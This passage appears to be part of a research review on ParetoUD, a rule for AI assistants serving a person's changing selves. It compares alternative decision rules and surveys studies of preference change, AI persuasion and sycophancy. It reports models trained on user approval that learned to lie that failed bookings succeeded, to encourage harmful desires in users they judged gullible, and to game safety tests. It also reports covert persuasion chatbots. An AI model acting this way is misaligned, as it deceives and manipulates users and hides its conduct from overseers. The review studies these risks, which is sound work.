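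Some of the alternatives train one model per objective, which would mean 100 models for 100 selves. Lee and colleagues use a single model, but they tested it with at most three objectives. It is rewarded for one response at a time and doesn't model how a user changes over weeks of conversation.

| Method | No worse than the baseline on every objective? | Pareto efficient? | Where it has been used |
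|---|---|---|---|
| Exact linear program | Yes | Yes | Small, fully known models |
| Satija and colleagues | With high probability, within a margin | Not guaranteed | Grids and patient records, mainly with two objectives |
| Cho and colleagues | With high probability, if the designer permits no decline | Not guaranteed | One-step decisions, two outcomes |
| Agnihotri (MOPO) | Only if the designer sets the thresholds that way | Aims for it | Language models, up to three objectives |
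| Lee and colleagues | No | Aims for it | Language models, up to three objectives |

### Learning one person's selves from other people

All these methods require knowing the objectives. For ParetoUD, that means knowing every reachable self and its reward function, although most of those selves don't exist at any given time. Carroll and colleagues outline a way to learn these reward functions from other people. For example, asking existing conspiracy theorists what they think could help estimate what Bob would think if he became one.

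Their algorithm starts with a large group of people whose current cognitive states are known. It groups them by state and learns one reward function for each state. It then uses records of how people changed over time to estimate how each action moves a person from one state to another. They present it only as a high-level approach. The closest precedent they know of is an earlier simulation, which inferred users' states from their histories but took the link between states and reward functions as given.

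The algorithm depends on strong assumptions. Different people must be able to share a cognitive state, and people in the same state must respond to the AI the same way. The group must include every state that matters, and the records must cover every kind of change.

Pooling people can hide an objection if their reward functions actually differ. Suppose the algorithm treats all tired people as one self, but a nudge to exercise raises reward by 20 points for half of them and lowers it by 10 for the other half. The pooled estimate is a gain of 5, so the algorithm allows the nudge even though half of them would veto it.

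The amount of data needed is a further obstacle. Cherukuri and Lala (2025), in *Learning Pareto-Optimal Rewards from Noisy Preferences*, study how to learn several objectives from people's inconsistent choices between pairs of options. They conclude that the number of comparisons needed grows in proportion to the number of objectives, and that halving the error requires four times as many comparisons, though they only sketch their proofs.

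### Missing selves and invented ones

UD protects only the selves on the designer's list. Suppose a designer learns the list from the heaviest users of Bob's feed, all of whom are already conspiracy theorists. The list then includes influenced Bob, who wants conspiracy content, but omits natural Bob. The AI shows the conspiracy content, which respects every veto in the linear program but makes natural Bob worse off. If influenced Bob were missing instead, the AI would do nothing, just as it would with the full list.

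Under ParetoUD, a self has a veto however unlikely it is, but rare selves are easy to miss. If one person in 1,000 is in a certain state, a designer has to sample about 3,000 people for a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If one person in a billion is in that state, the designer has to sample about 3 billion. A self that only a new and more persuasive AI could create won't appear in any existing data.

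A list can also include selves that don't exist, perhaps because the learning method inferred someone's preferences wrongly. The real selves keep their vetoes, so the AI still can't make them worse off than inaction would. But an invented self can block help that all the real ones want. If Taylor's list included a self who preferred being stuck, that self would veto both careers and the AI would leave Taylor stuck. A policy can also count as efficient only because an invented self likes it, even if every real self prefers another.

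### How uncertainty adds caution

Even with the right list, the estimated gains will contain errors. A standard error measures how far an estimate typically strays by chance. To be 95% confident that one self's gain is positive, a designer needs an estimate at least 1.64 standard errors above zero. The Bonferroni correction extends this to several selves by dividing the permitted 5% risk among them. With 100 selves, each gets 0.05%, and each estimate must be about 3.29 standard errors above zero. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the sample size, so confirming a gain of the same size takes about four times as much data per self as it would for one self alone.

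The required margin then rises slowly, to about 4.42 standard errors for 10,000 selves. Satija and colleagues similarly find that their error bound grows only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of objectives.

The correction provides limits that hold for all the selves at once. A designer doesn't need it if they chose a single policy before seeing the data and only want to avoid approving a harmful one. To be approved, a policy that harms some self would still have to pass that self's test, which it will do at most 5% of the time.

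But even without the correction, a good policy may rarely pass. Suppose a policy truly benefits each of 100 selves by 3 standard errors and the errors are independent. Each self's estimate exceeds the 1.64 threshold 91% of the time, but all 100 exceed it together only about once in 10,000 attempts. For a 90% chance that they all pass, each true gain would have to be about 4.7 standard errors, compared with 2.9 for a single self.

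These margins allow only for random errors. They don't help if the learning method is consistently wrong about what people want, for example because it treats every click on clickbait as a considered preference.

Searching through many policies makes a correction necessary again, because each harmful policy could pass by chance. With the 2,949 policies and two outcomes in the text-message experiment, a Bonferroni correction at the 90% confidence level that Cho and colleagues used would require a margin of about 4.1 standard errors. Some estimated margins in their data were as small as 0.008. A shortlist reduces the number of tests, but when the data are too noisy for any policy to pass, the AI falls back on the baseline. Under ParetoUD the baseline is inaction, so the AI may withhold help that every self would welcome.

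## Weaker rules that give up unanimity to allow more help

Under ParetoUD, a self that would lose a little can block a plan that another self would strongly prefer. A designer who finds this too cautious can weaken or remove the vetoes, but then needs another way to decide when one self's gain justifies another's loss. Most alternatives need information that ParetoUD doesn't, and most allow some of the steering that ParetoUD prevents.

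### Four options for Priya

An invented example makes the rules easier to compare. Priya is an ambitious lawyer who could become a more settled person. Her assistant can do nothing, coach her for a promotion, take over her paperwork, or persuade her to leave her job and move to a village. Moving would turn her into her settled self, which would otherwise happen only rarely. The gains are:

| | Ambitious Priya | Settled Priya |
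|---|---|---|
| Inaction | 0 | 0 |
| Coaching | +10 | −1 |
| Paperwork | +2 | +1 |
| Moving | −4 | +12 |

Suppose for now that the assistant can't choose at random. Only inaction and paperwork have UD, and both selves prefer paperwork to inaction, so ParetoUD selects paperwork. Settled Priya vetoes coaching over a single point, even though she would probably never exist if the assistant coached her.

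Adding up the gains with equal weights gives 9 for coaching, 3 for paperwork and 8 for moving, so the assistant coaches her. With a weight of 0.4 for ambitious Priya and 0.6 for settled Priya, the scores are 3.4, 1.4 and 5.6, and the assistant persuades her to move. It switches when ambitious Priya's weight falls below 13/27, or about 48%. A small change in the weights, or a change in one self's scale as in Taylor's case, can therefore determine whether the assistant advances her career or talks her out of it.

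Another approach lets a self veto a plan only if it would lose more than a set amount under that plan. A tolerance of 1 point allows the coaching, and a tolerance of 4 also allows moving. The designer still needs a second rule to choose among the allowed plans, and has to decide how much a point is worth to each self.

Stating the tolerance as a percentage of each self's range avoids the need for a common scale, but it means that a new way to harm a self can weaken that self's protection against existing harms. Settled Priya's gains range from −1 to 12, and coaching sets her back by 8% of that range. Moving sets ambitious Priya back by 29% of hers, so a 10% tolerance allows coaching but not moving. Now suppose the assistant becomes able to do something that ambitious Priya would score at −100. Her range grows from 14 points to 110, so moving sets her back by only 4% of it, and the tolerance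 allows moving too.

The assistant could also use the full tolerance again each time it replans. If it replans every week and each plan is allowed to leave settled Priya 1 point worse off, she can lose 52 points in a year.

A self's regret is how much less it gains under the chosen plan than under the plan it likes best. Paperwork leaves ambitious Priya 8 points short of her best and settled Priya 11 points short, so its largest regret is 11. The largest regret is 12 for inaction, 13 for coaching and 14 for moving, so an assistant that minimises the largest regret does the paperwork.

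Finally, the assistant could maximise the smallest gain of any self. The smallest gain is 0 for inaction, −1 for coaching, 1 for paperwork and −4 for moving, so the assistant again does the paperwork. This rule always satisfies UD, because inaction has a smallest gain of zero, so the chosen action's smallest gain is at least zero and no self loses. The rule therefore keeps all of ParetoUD's protection, but it permits no help that the vetoes would block.

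### What the rules allow in Bob's case

Bob's original case shows which kinds of steering each rule lets back in. Each piece of conspiracy content costs natural Bob 110 points and gives influenced Bob 200. Over three steps, without randomising, the results are:

| Rule | Choice for Priya | What the rule needs besides a baseline | Pieces of content shown to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParetoUD | Paperwork | Nothing | 0 |
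| Largest worst-case gain | Paperwork | A common scale | 0 |
| Smallest worst-case regret | Paperwork | A common scale | 2 |
| Equal weights | Coaching | A common scale and weights | 3 |
| Weights of 0.4 (ambitious or natural self) and 0.6 | Moving | A common scale and weights | 3 |
| Tolerated loss of 1, then equal weights | Coaching | A common scale, a tolerance and weights | 0 |

The tolerance protects Bob only because it is small. A tolerance of 110 would allow one piece of content, and 330 would allow all three.

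The regret rule agrees with ParetoUD about Priya but fails badly with Bob. It shows him two pieces of content, which leaves natural Bob 220 points short of his best and influenced Bob 200 short, whereas any other number would leave one of them at least 330 short. Carroll and colleagues expected trouble from this rule because someone can always choose the selves' scales so that it favours manipulation, but with Bob it does so even on the original scales.

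The worst-case rule protects Bob only if it measures each self's gain relative to inaction. Suppose it used each self's total reward instead. Doing nothing gives influenced Bob −300, while showing one piece of content gives natural Bob −80 and influenced Bob −100. The worst total is higher with the content, so the AI would show it.

### Choosing by lottery

If Priya's assistant can choose at random, ParetoUD no longer selects the paperwork. Suppose the assistant coaches her with probability 16/27, or about 59%, and otherwise persuades her to move. The expected gains are

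$$\tfrac{16}{27}(10) + \tfrac{11}{27}(-4) \approx 4.3 \quad \text{and} \quad \tfrac{16}{27}(-1) + \tfrac{11}{27}(12) \approx 4.3$$

Both selves expect to gain more from this than from the paperwork. Critch (2017) proves in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* that if an AI can choose at random between policies, a policy is Pareto optimal exactly when some choice of weights makes it the best one. No weights make the paperwork best, so some lottery must beat it.

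But as with Maya's coin toss, either result leaves one self worse off than inaction would. Once lotteries are available, the paperwork is inefficient under ParetoUD, even though it is the only plan certain to benefit both selves.

ParetoUD allows any probability of coaching from 2/7 to 12/13, and maximising the smallest gain selects 16/27. The designer should maximise the smallest gain only among policies that already satisfy ParetoUD, because this rule ranks gains of 1 and 1 equally with gains of 1 and 5.

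This way of breaking ties requires comparing the selves' gains on a common scale. If settled Priya used numbers ten times as large, equalising the gains would mean coaching her 86% of the time. Her expected gain would fall from 4.3 of her original points to 0.8, while ambitious Priya's would rise to 8.1. A self that exaggerates therefore loses under this rule, although it would benefit under equal weights. Multiplying the gains instead gives a similar division, 4.5 and 4.1, and needs no common scale.

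### A person as a collective of selves

In *Choosing for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew offers a justification for the weights. He argues that somebody facing a choice such as whether to adopt a child should act as a collective of selves rather than as a single unified person, with the collective valuing outcomes by the kind of weighted average he uses in his test for nudges.

One way to put the selves on a common scale is the zero-one rule, which gives each self's worst option 0 and its best option 1. If Priya's selves are weighted equally, coaching and moving tie with a total of 1 each. Suppose the assistant gains another option, which ambitious Priya scores at −18 and settled Priya at 0. Neither self would choose it, but it lowers the bottom of ambitious Priya's scale, so moving now counts as 0.5 for her instead of 0. Moving now totals 1.5 and coaching still totals 1, so the assistant persuades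 her to move.

Influence can also return through the weights. Suppose each self's weight is the share of time Bob spends as that self. If the AI shows him conspiracy content at all three steps, he is natural for one step and influenced for two. Natural Bob scores the whole sequence at −300 and influenced Bob at 300, so the average is

$$\tfrac{1}{3}(-300) + \tfrac{2}{3}(300) = 100$$

compared with 30 for inaction. The AI converts him, and the conversion itself supplies most of the weight that justifies it. Natural Bob could prevent this by reserving more than 45% of the weight for himself in advance. Pettigrew's approach leaves him free to do that, but an assistant would have to know that he had done so, and keep to it after he changed his mind.

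L. A. Paul's objection to the "as judged by themselves" test prompted Pettigrew's work on nudges. She had earlier argued that people have no rational basis for decisions that change the self, and Carroll and colleagues report that she was not convinced by Pettigrew's framework. If she is right, an assistant can't discover the correct weights by reasoning about what Priya's selves value, and whoever chooses the weights is making the decision for Priya.

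Carroll and colleagues are more favourable, but they worry that people who reconsider their weights at every decision could make inconsistent plans. Suppose Priya always gives her present self 80% of the weight. She chooses the coaching while ambitious, but halfway through, a long holiday leaves her settled. If she abandons the coaching, each self loses 2 points, and moving late has only half its usual effect, −2 for her ambitious self and +6 for her settled self. The totals would be −4 and +4, compared with +10 and −1 for finishing the coaching. By her new weights, switching scores 2.4 and finishing scores 1.2, so she switches. If she had moved at the start, her settled self would have gained 12 instead of 4, and her ambitious self would still have lost 4.

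### Weights that follow accurate predictions

An example in *Servant of Many Masters* shows why fixed weights fail people with different beliefs. Two people own a robot that will divide a cake between them. Each values a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. One is 90% sure the cake will be red, and the other is 90% sure it will be green. Each gets 20 if the robot always splits the cake, but expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 if it gives the whole cake to whoever predicted the colour correctly.

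No fixed weights produce that result. If each person's weight is between one third and two thirds, the robot splits the cake, and if one person's weight is above two thirds, that person gets all of it whatever the colour. The weights have to depend on the colour. Critch proves that, under any efficient policy, each party's weight at a given moment is proportional to

$$w_j \times P_j(\text{what the AI has observed} \mid \text{what it has done})$$

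where w is the party's starting weight and P is the probability that the party's own beliefs gave to those observations.

The proof uses an imaginary weighted coin toss to decide whose picture of the world is true. An efficient policy would be best for an AI that doesn't know how the coin landed. As evidence arrives, the AI revises its estimate of which picture is true, and the weights change with that estimate. If everyone holds the same beliefs, the weights stay fixed.

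Under ParetoUD, the weights would not need to change, because the AI's forecast replaces every self's beliefs. A designer who wanted to respect the selves' own beliefs would have to let the weights change. That might help natural Bob, since the weight on influenced Bob would fall whenever a conspiracy theory led him to a false prediction. But an AI could also create a self that gains weight because its predictions are accurate, for instance by telling it what the AI is about to do.

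The shifts can also change decisions that have nothing to do with the predictions. Suppose Priya's selves start with equal weights, which favour coaching, and then her town elects a new mayor. If ambitious Priya gave this result a 30% chance and settled Priya gave it 60%, their weights become one third and two thirds. The assistant now persuades her to move, even though the mayor has no bearing on her career.

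Critch's result also assumes that the parties know one another's beliefs and choose the policy before the AI starts. Two nations could do that, but a person's future self can't, because it doesn't exist yet. The agreement is also efficient only according to the parties' own expectations when they make it. Once the robot sees the cake, one owner gets 30 and the other gets nothing, whereas splitting it would have given them a total of 40.

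### Screening out illegitimate selves

A designer could instead keep the vetoes but deny them to selves that arise through illegitimate influence. The suspicious Bob who blocks help with his calendar would lose his veto, as would the influenced Bob whose demands bring conspiracy content back, but natural Bob's objections would still count.

The difficulty is deciding which influence is legitimate. Nora Ammann calls this the problem of legitimate value change, and Carroll and colleagues cite her work when they explain that ParetoUD is meant to avoid it. Nothing in the model distinguishes Bob's case from tired Diana's, so a screen must use other information.

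Two published scoring guides for AI conversations indicate what that information might be. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use chatbots in practice, has a rubric for detecting when an AI has distorted a user's values. A change of position doesn't count as distortion if the user thoughtfully considers and integrates the AI's view and feels that the new position authentically represents their values. Regret over an action doesn't count either if the user simply dislikes how it turned out. Any distortion must be attributable to the AI rather than to, say, friends, therapy or a religious community.

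*HumanAgencyBench* (2025) tests how well assistants support people's control over their own lives by scoring the assistants' conduct. An assistant loses 5 points for directly pressing users to abandon a value they have stated, 4 for telling them to act against it, and 3 for subtle tactics such as unsolicited counterarguments.

The two guides can give different results for the same change. If an assistant volunteers a counterargument and the user changes their mind after careful thought, the change can count as genuine moral learning under the first guide, while the second penalises the assistant. Neither guide was designed as a screen, and each has a weakness when used as one. A thorough manipulation could pass the first, because Influenced Bob might sincerely feel that his new views are authentic. The second could penalise a teacher for raising an objection that a pupil had not considered.

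Mistakes matter because a screened-out self loses all protection, and when there are only two selves, the other then decides everything. If a designer wrongly removes settled Priya, the assistant coaches Priya, and her settled self loses only 1 point. If the designer wrongly removes ambitious Priya, perhaps because her employer shaped her ambitions, the assistant talks her out of a career she values.

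### Limiting how preferences develop

Kanwal and Tran, who expect ParetoUD to recommend inaction too often, propose to regulate how an AI changes people instead of counting vetoes. In their model, a person has several layers of preference, from momentary wants through practical goals and commitments to abstract values. The model tracks the person's beliefs separately from these. The AI maximises its estimate of the person's true well-being, which includes both flourishing and satisfied preferences, under five conditions:

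| Condition | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Inner coherence | Total conflict between the layers of preference stays below a limit |
| Reflective endorsement | The final self's dissatisfaction with what happened stays below a limit |
| Bounded influence | The person stays close to how they would have developed under a baseline policy |
| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors in beliefs that shape preferences do not grow, on average |
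| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the AI is about what the person wants, the more it keeps their options open |

A tight limit on influence would stop the assistant from persuading Priya to move, because moving turns her into a different self. It would allow the coaching, which leaves her much as she is, even though settled Priya loses a point. The choice between coaching and paperwork would then depend on the AI's estimate of her well-being, so somebody would still have to decide what counts as well-being.

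Epistemic integrity is the most useful addition. It can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because conspiracy content spreads false beliefs and a nudge to exercise need not. It would also allow algebra lessons that a bored pupil would veto. Because it covers only factual errors, it wouldn't stop an AI from steering people with carefully selected truths or moral persuasion.

Two of the other conditions, coherence and reflective endorsement, can favour steering. Suppose Alice wants burgers but is committed to eating well, so her layers of preference conflict. Her assistant can reduce the conflict by helping her keep the commitment or by soothing her until she gives it up, and the coherence formula doesn't favour either. If she gives it up, reflective endorsement depends only on Alice's final view, and by then she is content. The conditions on influence and factual error would have to prevent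 the assistant from steering her this way.

The formula for bounded influence has gaps of its own. With π as the AI's policy and π₀ as the baseline, it measures

$$\Delta(t) = d\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\theta_t],\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[\theta_t]\big)$$

which is the distance between the person's average preferences under the two policies at step t. If an AI has an even chance of pushing Bob to one political extreme or the other, the average may not move at all. Carroll and colleagues' definition of influence would catch this, because it compares the probabilities of every sequence of selves.

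Kanwal and Tran cap this distance at each step and cap its sum over time. The cap at each step limits how far the person has moved from the baseline, although they intend it to limit the speed of change. A sudden change just under the cap is therefore allowed, while a slow, welcome change eventually exceeds it. The sum counts a lasting change again at every step, so if lessons permanently shift a pupil's preferences by 0.1, that shift alone reaches a total cap of 5 after 50 steps.

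### How far the conditions can be measured

Kanwal and Tran present a mathematical sketch, with no experiments on people. They acknowledge that the sketch doesn't specify the layers of preference, the measures of distance, the limits or the baseline, and they treat each as an open research question.

Factual error is the easiest to measure, at least for claims with known answers. One suggested measure is the Brier score, which squares the gap between a person's stated probability and the truth. Someone who gives a false claim a 20% chance has an error of 0.04, which rises to 0.49 if an AI raises that chance to 70%. But the condition applies to every relevant belief at every step, so it could forbid a teacher from using a simplification that is slightly wrong but helps pupils understand the full account later.

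Researchers could estimate an AI's average influence by giving it to some people at random and comparing their later choices with those of people who didn't get it, but they could not observe how any one person would have developed without it. Measuring inner conflict is harder, because the result depends on how the researcher divides preferences into layers. Asking about preferences can also change them. For example, people view a medical treatment more favourably when a question gives its survival rate instead of the equivalent death rate.

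Asking people at the end seems a simple way to measure reflective endorsement, but their answers may depend on the end date the designer chooses. A person may endorse a choice after a month and regret it after ten years. The proposal gives no formula for empowerment. Earlier work measures it by how strongly an agent's actions determine what happens next. Kanwal and Tran want it to cover a person's ability to form new beliefs and preferences too, but they give no method for measuring that.

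Every measurement of influence depends on the baseline. Kanwal and Tran suggest minimal intervention as the baseline in some settings and a human tutor in education, so that not all teaching counts as a departure from the norm. But a company that chose its existing highly addictive feed as the baseline could keep influencing its users and record no influence. Kanwal and Tran accept that a baseline of no intervention is inadequate when a person's existing preferences reflect addiction or discrimination, as Rosa's lack of interest in studying did. An AI might then need to change those preferences, and somebody would have to decide which changes were improvements.

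## Evidence on how people's judgments shift and how AI shifts them

In their work on ParetoUD, Carroll and colleagues used small invented examples and left real human data to future research. As of early December 2026, no published study appears to have tested ParetoUD with real users or trained a system to follow it. There is evidence, though, on two of its premises: that one person's judgments conflict over time, and that an AI can change them.

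### How often people contradict themselves

In *Moral Change or Noise*, Keswani and colleagues asked people to choose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in up to eight ways, including their number of dependent children, years on the waiting list and past violent crimes. Participants made 60 such choices per session, in up to five sessions about two days apart. Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, with the patients and their features reordered each time so that people wouldn't recognise the pairs.

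The researchers analysed the 404 of 1,410 participants who gave valid responses in at least three sessions. For each repeated pair, they measured how often people departed from their own more common answer. The average rate was between 6% and 20%, and it was highest for pairs in which each patient had several points in their favour. Someone who departs from their usual answer 10% of the time will contradict themselves 18% of the time when they see the same pair twice (2 × 0.1 × 0.9).

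This inconsistency makes people harder to predict. The researchers split the participants at the median on two measures: how consistently they answered the repeated pairs, and how well a simple model of their choices in one session matched a model from another. They trained a separate neural network on each person's choices. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher for the 153 people in the less stable half on both measures than for the 147 in the more stable half on both. With a single language model trained on everyone's choices, the difference was 5 points, but it made more errors for every group. For the least stable people, predictions also tended to get worse as the training data aged.

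Participants were laypeople making hypothetical decisions, and no AI was trying to change their minds. Even those who completed all five sessions did so in only about eight days, so the study can't show how much people's values change over years.

### Telling a new self from a slip

Some of these reversals must be slips, and others may be real changes of mind. Keswani and colleagues looked for patterns that might distinguish the two. People who answered the repeated pairs consistently tended to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. The least stable group kept using many features and changing how much weight they gave each one.

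But each pattern could have more than one cause. Someone who ends up deciding mainly by life expectancy may have worked out what matters to them, or may be tired of reading about eight features. The researchers think an AI should follow the first kind of change and ignore the second. They conclude that choices alone aren't enough to tell the two apart, and that people would also have to explain their reasons.

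Under ParetoUD, treating a mistaken answer as the judgment of a new self would add a false veto. Suppose Alice always wants her assistant's help but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. A designer who asks her once in each of five sessions, and treats each answer as a separate self, has a 41% chance of recording at least one objection (1 − 0.9⁵). With 20 sessions, the chance is 88%. Error rates in the kidney study ranged from 6% to 20%. Over five sessions, the chance of a false veto would be 27% at the lowest rate and 67% at the highest.

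Taking the majority of Alice's five answers would cut the chance of a false veto to under 1%. But if she really turned against the help just before the last session, her four earlier answers would still form the majority. A better check is to ask twice within each session. If her slips are independent, she will wrongly object both times in only 1% of sessions, so a repeated objection is good evidence that something has changed. The kidney study repeated its pairs within sessions, but its figure of 6% to 20% combines reversals within and between sessions.

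Someone who repeats an objection might still be objecting because they are tired. Keswani and colleagues would discount an answer given while tired, whereas ParetoUD gives Alice a veto even when she is tired. More data wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it is about which states of mind should count.

### How far AI can move an opinion

The largest field test of covert persuasion found that it had very little effect. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot, let registered voters use it for four weeks, and then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to different versions. For eight weeks, one version had instructions to argue against the user's view of a universal basic income whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other participants used the chatbot without those instructions,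 and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income at the end.

The covert version moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation. On a question about paying everyone $1,500 a month, the covert version produced a shift of about 1 percentage point and the open conversation about 21. The true covert effect on that question could easily be zero, since the 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points.

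Covert persuasion failed partly because it rarely happened. The chatbot brought up basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people assigned to the covert version never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Rarity doesn't fully explain the failure, because people whose earlier conversations had offered the most openings received more than twice as many covert arguments as those with the fewest, yet their views shifted no more. The covert remarks were also short, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open version.

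For ParetoUD, the 21 points matter more than the 1 point, because even unlikely selves have a veto and any chatbot can argue openly. A net shift of 21 points means the conversation changed the answers of at least 21% of participants.

The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, so some of it may have faded. They have better evidence on persistence from another test on the same platform, where they gave people an incentive to discuss social media with the chatbot. A version that favoured social media moved attitudes by 0.168 standard deviations compared with a balanced version. Three weeks later the difference was 0.101, about 60% of the original effect.

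*AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports an experiment in which an AI tried either to strengthen or to weaken people's views on issues such as housing and immigration. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their beliefs, with effects lasting up to 21 days, but there was no sign that they could increase it. This is mildly reassuring about lock-in, although an AI can also lock in a view by preventing people from changing their minds, without making them more confident.

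Persuasive ability also varies between systems. For *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) ran two survey experiments with 19,145 people. They found that seven leading models were more persuasive overall than standard campaign advertisements, and that Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive. A designer therefore can't use the same list of a user's reachable selves for every model.

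### When the preference is for the AI itself

People can change their opinion on basic income without changing what they want from their own lives. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) came closer to measuring a change in what people want for themselves in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. They asked people whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to one or the other. After a five-minute text conversation, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI said they would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The comparison covers 944 people in two experiments, one using GPT-4o and the other Claude Opus 4.6.

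The test statistics in the paper imply that about 68% of the AI group had preferred an AI at the start, so that group's overall preference hardly moved. Among people who talked to a stranger, the share preferring an AI fell from about 62% to 45.5%. Most of the final gap between the groups therefore came from people becoming more willing to talk to a stranger again, rather than from the AI winning over a quarter of its users. Whether the AI influenced its users depends on whether the baseline is a conversation with a stranger or no conversation, and the experiments had no group without a conversation.

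Part of the change may also have come from people correcting their beliefs about the AI. People who talked to it rated its emotional support higher than they had expected. Among those who had originally wanted a human, the rating rose to the level that people who chose the AI had expected. Someone who learns that a service is better than they thought can choose it more often without any change in what they value.

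Shi and colleagues also ran a 28-day trial with OpenAI, in which 981 people talked to ChatGPT every day. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations were personal. If this shift means that people came to value human company less, it is the kind of influence that worries Carroll and colleagues. Their later selves would miss the AI more, so they would score inaction lower and be easier to satisfy.

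### Flattery, opinions and values

Suppose an assistant flatters Bob by telling him that his favourite conspiracy theory is well argued. His opinion has changed if he becomes surer that the theory is true, and his values have also changed if he starts to want conspiracy content for its own sake.

ParetoUD treats flattery, changed opinions and changed values differently. Flattery alone adds no new self with a veto, so what matters is whether any existing self minds it. If all of Bob's selves enjoy praise and none cares about accuracy, flattery has UD, and an honest assistant might fail Pareto efficiency. A changed value adds a self with its own veto. A changed opinion matters less if it affects only Bob's predictions, because ParetoUD uses the AI's predictions instead.

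Most research on AI flattery, usually called sycophancy, measures only the AI's replies. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), for instance, defines sycophancy as endorsing a user's false belief that the prompt reveals. Researchers can measure this without finding out whether the user believed the reply or came to want more replies like it.

*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) simulates how a chatbot's flattery affects users who update their beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. Some of these users know that the chatbot may be flattering them but not how often, and they try to work this out as they go. Even they can become confident in something false. Moderate flattery can mislead them more than heavy flattery, because they notice heavy flattery and grow sceptical. The simulation can't show how often real users are misled.

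### Training on approval

Systems that learn from users' approval have a reason to flatter. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, gave an early demonstration. They took Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. They used four settings:

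| Setting | What the simulated user rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage the desire |
| Booking a ticket | Not hearing about an error | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded, or to talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice on a risky action | A good experience after taking the action | To leave out the drawbacks |
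| Political questions | Agreement | To agree with even extreme views |

The model learned these habits within a few rounds. In the therapy setting, it did so even when only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. It identified them from background details that suggested they were gullible or dependent, and it behaved well with nearly everyone else. Adding safety training data did little to prevent the behaviour but improved scores on safety tests. Using another model to filter out bad conversations worked better, though it sometimes led to subtler manipulation.

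Still, the experiment provides limited evidence about AI changing users. In the therapy setting, the model found people whose approval was easy to win, but conversations lasted only one or two exchanges, so it had no time to make anyone easier to please. The advice setting comes closest to an influence incentive, because the model gained by changing what the user did, but Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic.

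The booking case shows how much ParetoUD would depend on what a designer uses as the reward. A traveller whose reward function scores having a ticket would be worse off if the AI lied than if it did nothing, so ParetoUD would rule out the lie. If the designer had estimated her reward function from her immediate ratings, ParetoUD would allow it.

More recent work suggests that human ratings favour flattery only slightly. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, examined three collections of human choices between AI responses. In one, people chose the more agreeable response 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time. In another, the figures were 15.8% and 14.3%. Much of the preference for agreement came from cases where the user was right. When users made unsupported claims about themselves, raters in the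 second collection tended to prefer the less agreeable response.

The same researchers then studied training in which another AI gives the ratings. They picked 20 values that seemed likely to reward agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and had a language model write scoring rules for them. The rule for social harmony favoured responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 1,000 training steps, a small Llama model agreed inappropriately in 39.9% of test cases when the rules favoured these values, 36.9% when they favoured the opposite, and 37.9% with a neutral rule. With 20 randomly chosen values, the differences went in both directions.

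Information about the user had a larger effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models 3,298 test messages written for invented users. Adding a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini, while a profile of someone else made little difference. An AI following ParetoUD would need to know far more about a user than fits in one paragraph. The results for Claude suggest that such knowledge needn't increase inappropriate agreement much, but a designer would have to check this.

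### Assistants in everyday use

Two incidents in 2025 show that these problems aren't confined to experiments. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite the first, in April, when OpenAI rolled back a version of GPT-4o because it was sycophantic. Velez and colleagues recount the second, in May, when the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Neither incident shows how many users changed their minds.

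Users' accounts are vivid but weak evidence. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) collects online comments about flattery by chatbots. Some people stopped conversing with the AI and used it only for practical tasks. One commenter wrote, "Out of loneliness, you begin accepting it." People who complain about flattery have noticed it, so their comments can't show how often it goes unnoticed.

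The field experiment on covert persuasion gives firmer evidence that users push back. People assigned to the covert version rated the chatbot as more biased (by 0.12 standard deviations) and were less inclined to keep using it (by 0.11). But covert replies scored 0.41 standard deviations higher than openly persuasive ones on a model trained to predict what users like. Training an assistant on approval, which encourages it to agree with users, may therefore also discourage it from openly arguing with them.

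AI assistants also have few natural opportunities to steer people politically. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of conversations with Claude in the United States in late September 2026, weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.5% of the conversations concerned elections or voting, and in about 0.01% the user asked for a recommendation on how to vote. These figures don't cover personal advice, through which an assistant can also influence people.

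### What a test of UD would have to ask

Each study made a different comparison from the one that UD requires:

| Study | What the researchers compared | Whose judgment they recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Keswani and colleagues | The same person's choices at different times | The person's at each session, with no AI acting |
| Velez and colleagues | A persuasive chatbot and an ordinary one | Users' views of a policy and of the chatbot |
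| Shi and colleagues, five-minute experiments | An AI and a human stranger | Users' choice of partner for next time |
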